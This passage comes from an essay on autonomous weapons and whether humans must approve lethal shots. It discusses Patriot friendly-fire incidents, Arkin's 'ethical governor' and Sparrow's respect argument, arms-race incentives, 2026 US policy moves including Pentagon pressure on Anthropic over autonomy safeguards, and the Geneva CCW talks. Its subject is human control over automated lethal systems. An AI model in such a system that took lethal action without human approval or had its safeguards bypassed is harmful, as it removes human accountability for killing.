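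A person therefore approved this shot, with far more time than the operator in the first example had, so it was a case of automation bias as much as of automatic fire. In the second shooting, on 2 April, Patriot missiles killed Nathan White, a US Navy pilot, after the system misidentified his F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. By Scharre's account, an officer had ordered the launchers to be made ready but had not ordered them to fire, and they fired because they were in automatic mode.

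The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005. It found that Patriot had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and that these engagements had almost certainly succeeded. Over the same period, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The board criticised Patriot's largely automatic operation, which suited heavy missile attacks but not airspace full of friendly aircraft, and recommended giving operators more involvement and control.

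The share of false alarms depends heavily on the ratio of missiles to aircraft. Suppose the system recognises every missile but mistakes one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile. Over 41,000 flights it makes about four such mistakes, so friendly aircraft cause nearly a third of its 13 alarms, and nine enemy missiles cause the rest. If the enemy had fired 900 missiles, friendly aircraft would have caused fewer than 1% of the alarms.

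Firing at every alarm could still save lives overall. Suppose the alarms come from four aircraft carrying two people each and nine missiles that would each kill 20. Automatic fire kills eight people, while holding fire lets 180 die. But the crews had other options. Suppose a short check catches half of the mistakes and lets through one missile in 100. With nine missiles, the check saves about four lives and leads to about two deaths. With 900 missiles and the same four aircraft, it still saves four lives but leads to 180 deaths. Someone should therefore decide, before the shooting starts, how much time operators get, and change it when the threat changes.

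A person who has time to decide can still decide badly. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people aboard. The captain had a few minutes and gave the order himself. The US Navy's investigation found that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly shown the airliner climbing, while crew members, who were also fighting gunboats, believed it was diving towards them.

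### Arkin on restraint and Sparrow on respect

The roboticist Ronald Arkin argues in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010) that machines might eventually obey the law of war better than soldiers do, though not perfectly. He cites a US Army survey of troops in Iraq in which about 10% reported mistreating civilians, and fewer than half of the soldiers agreed that civilians deserved dignity and respect. Anger and fear would not affect a machine's judgment. Arkin proposes adding an "ethical governor", software that would block any unlawful shot.

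Arkin's case depends less on speed than on his point that a robot need not protect itself and can therefore wait. A soldier at a checkpoint who sees a car racing towards him may have four seconds before it can kill him. A robot could let the car arrive. If the brakes had failed, the family inside would survive, and if the car held a bomb, the army would lose a robot. But if a robot can wait until it is certain, it can often wait for a person to decide. Arkin's strongest example therefore gives little reason to remove the human, at least while the robot can still communicate with one.

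His claim about legal compliance is more plausible than it was in 2010, because current AI models can apply the law to complicated facts. Their performance against an enemy working hard to deceive them is less certain. A government that intended to break the law could also switch off the governor, whereas some of its soldiers might refuse to take part.

In *Robots and Respect* (2016), the philosopher Robert Sparrow accepts that the case for autonomous targeting is stronger in some restricted settings than critics usually admit. He still thinks autonomous targeting fails to respect the humanity of the enemy. He draws on Thomas Nagel's idea that even people trying to kill each other must relate to each other as persons, so that an attacker could in principle justify the attack to its victim. If a machine chooses the victim, perhaps no person stood in that relation to him.

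This argument does not count against destroying an incoming missile, which helps to explain why missile defences trouble so few people. Sparrow recognises that the argument has a difficulty, because its strongest form requires the robot itself to do the killing. If the robot is only a means that soldiers use, whether using it shows disrespect depends largely on convention, as with other insults. Sparrow still thinks that disrespect by convention is enough to justify a ban.

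Artillery is a difficult comparison for Sparrow's argument, because a gunner who shells a wood 20 km away may know nothing about the men in it, and few people think that this alone wrongs them. But someone did decide to attack those men in that wood, whereas a person who sends out a machine with a list of permitted targets may not have decided to attack anyone in particular. Sparrow's argument therefore seems most convincing against weapons that search a wide area for a long time and choose individual people, which are also the weapons for which the argument from speed is weakest.

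### When each side's speed is the other's reason

A state may admit that its people have time to decide and still argue against requiring their approval, because an enemy without that requirement will act first. Suppose two navies would each lose four ships in a war if both required a person to approve attacks on crewed vessels. If only one removes the requirement, it loses two ships and the other loses eight. If both remove it, each loses six, because exchanges escalate before anyone can stop them. Each navy therefore loses fewer ships by removing the requirement, whatever the other does, but if both remove it, each loses two more than if both had kept it.

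In that example, either navy can keep its people in charge, so neither can use "ought implies can" to excuse removing them. Keeping them would put a navy at a disadvantage, which is a reason to seek an agreement that binds both sides. But such an agreement would be hard to check, because the same drone may be able to fly with or without a person approving its targets, and an inspector can't see the difference from outside.

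Purely defensive automation puts less pressure on the other side to decide quickly. A gun that shoots down missiles near a ship doesn't shorten anyone else's time to decide unless it shields an attacker or leads the enemy to build faster missiles. That is a reason to treat such a gun differently from an autonomous weapon that searches for targets, even if both run on similar software.

Unreliable communications, like speed, add to the pressure to let weapons act without human approval. According to War on the Rocks, American forces are preparing to fight in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications. A drone that loses contact with its operator can't receive approval, however much time is available. Here too, a person decided to send it, knowing that it might lose contact. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, mentions a Russian munition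 that reportedly picks targets without an operator. Huq's worry that machines make coercion cheap also applies to such weapons.

American policy has begun to treat procurement as urgent too. As CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* explains, the president told the Pentagon in a memorandum of 5 June 2026 to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year. A week later, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, that a rushed revision could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. Gallego added that adversaries might trick hastily fielded weapons into such incidents to make allied countries stop hosting American forces.

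In a November memo, Hegseth told officials to record any delay or refusal of a request to use counter-drone weapons as a "risk of inaction" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). The memo covers approving, buying and fielding these weapons, not firing them. It is sensible to count the harm from delay, since a base without defences is in real danger. But officials who have weeks to review a weapon can't claim they had too little time to deliberate, as an operator with three seconds can. If they recorded only the risks of waiting and not the risks of hurrying, they would have an incentive to approve weapons like the Patriot battery that misidentified the Tornado.

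Suppliers also face this pressure. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Pentagon took coercive action against the AI company Anthropic in early 2026, after it refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons. The Senate panel's draft would put the requirements of human judgment and responsibility into law, so a defence secretary couldn't remove them by rewriting a directive.

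### The decision in Geneva

On 21 November 2026, governments meeting under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties, agreed to start drafting international rules on autonomous weapons. According to the chair, Julien Thöni, cited in The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026), the drafting would take place over the next two years. Nearly 100 countries had supported negotiations on a legally binding ban.

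The conference didn't commit to binding rules. Its decisions require consensus, so one government can block a proposal that all the others support. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations. Activists also blamed the United States, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that it could be viewed less favourably.

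Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed talks on rules that could prevent or limit killing by machines without human control or accountability. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), summarising a report in the Guardian, says the seven countries wanted to finish a binding treaty within a year. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, complained afterwards that technology was moving faster than diplomacy.

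Governments also use different terms for the human role. The United States asks for appropriate human judgment. The Cove, an Australian Army website, quotes British doctrine as requiring "meaningful human control" through involvement that suits the context, while NATO's principles refer to "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility. A commander can exercise judgment before launch and then lose contact with the weapon, whereas control suggests that someone can still affect what it does. The British reference to context leaves some room for exceptions.

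The difference hardly matters for a ship's gun, because a commander can set limits in advance and a supervisor can stop it. It matters much more for a drone that searches for people over two hours. That leaves time to consult a person, so a rule written for 11-second emergencies should not cover it. The drafters could limit any exemption to local defence against uncrewed weapons when a person can't respond in time. That would protect the sailors without exempting every fast weapon.
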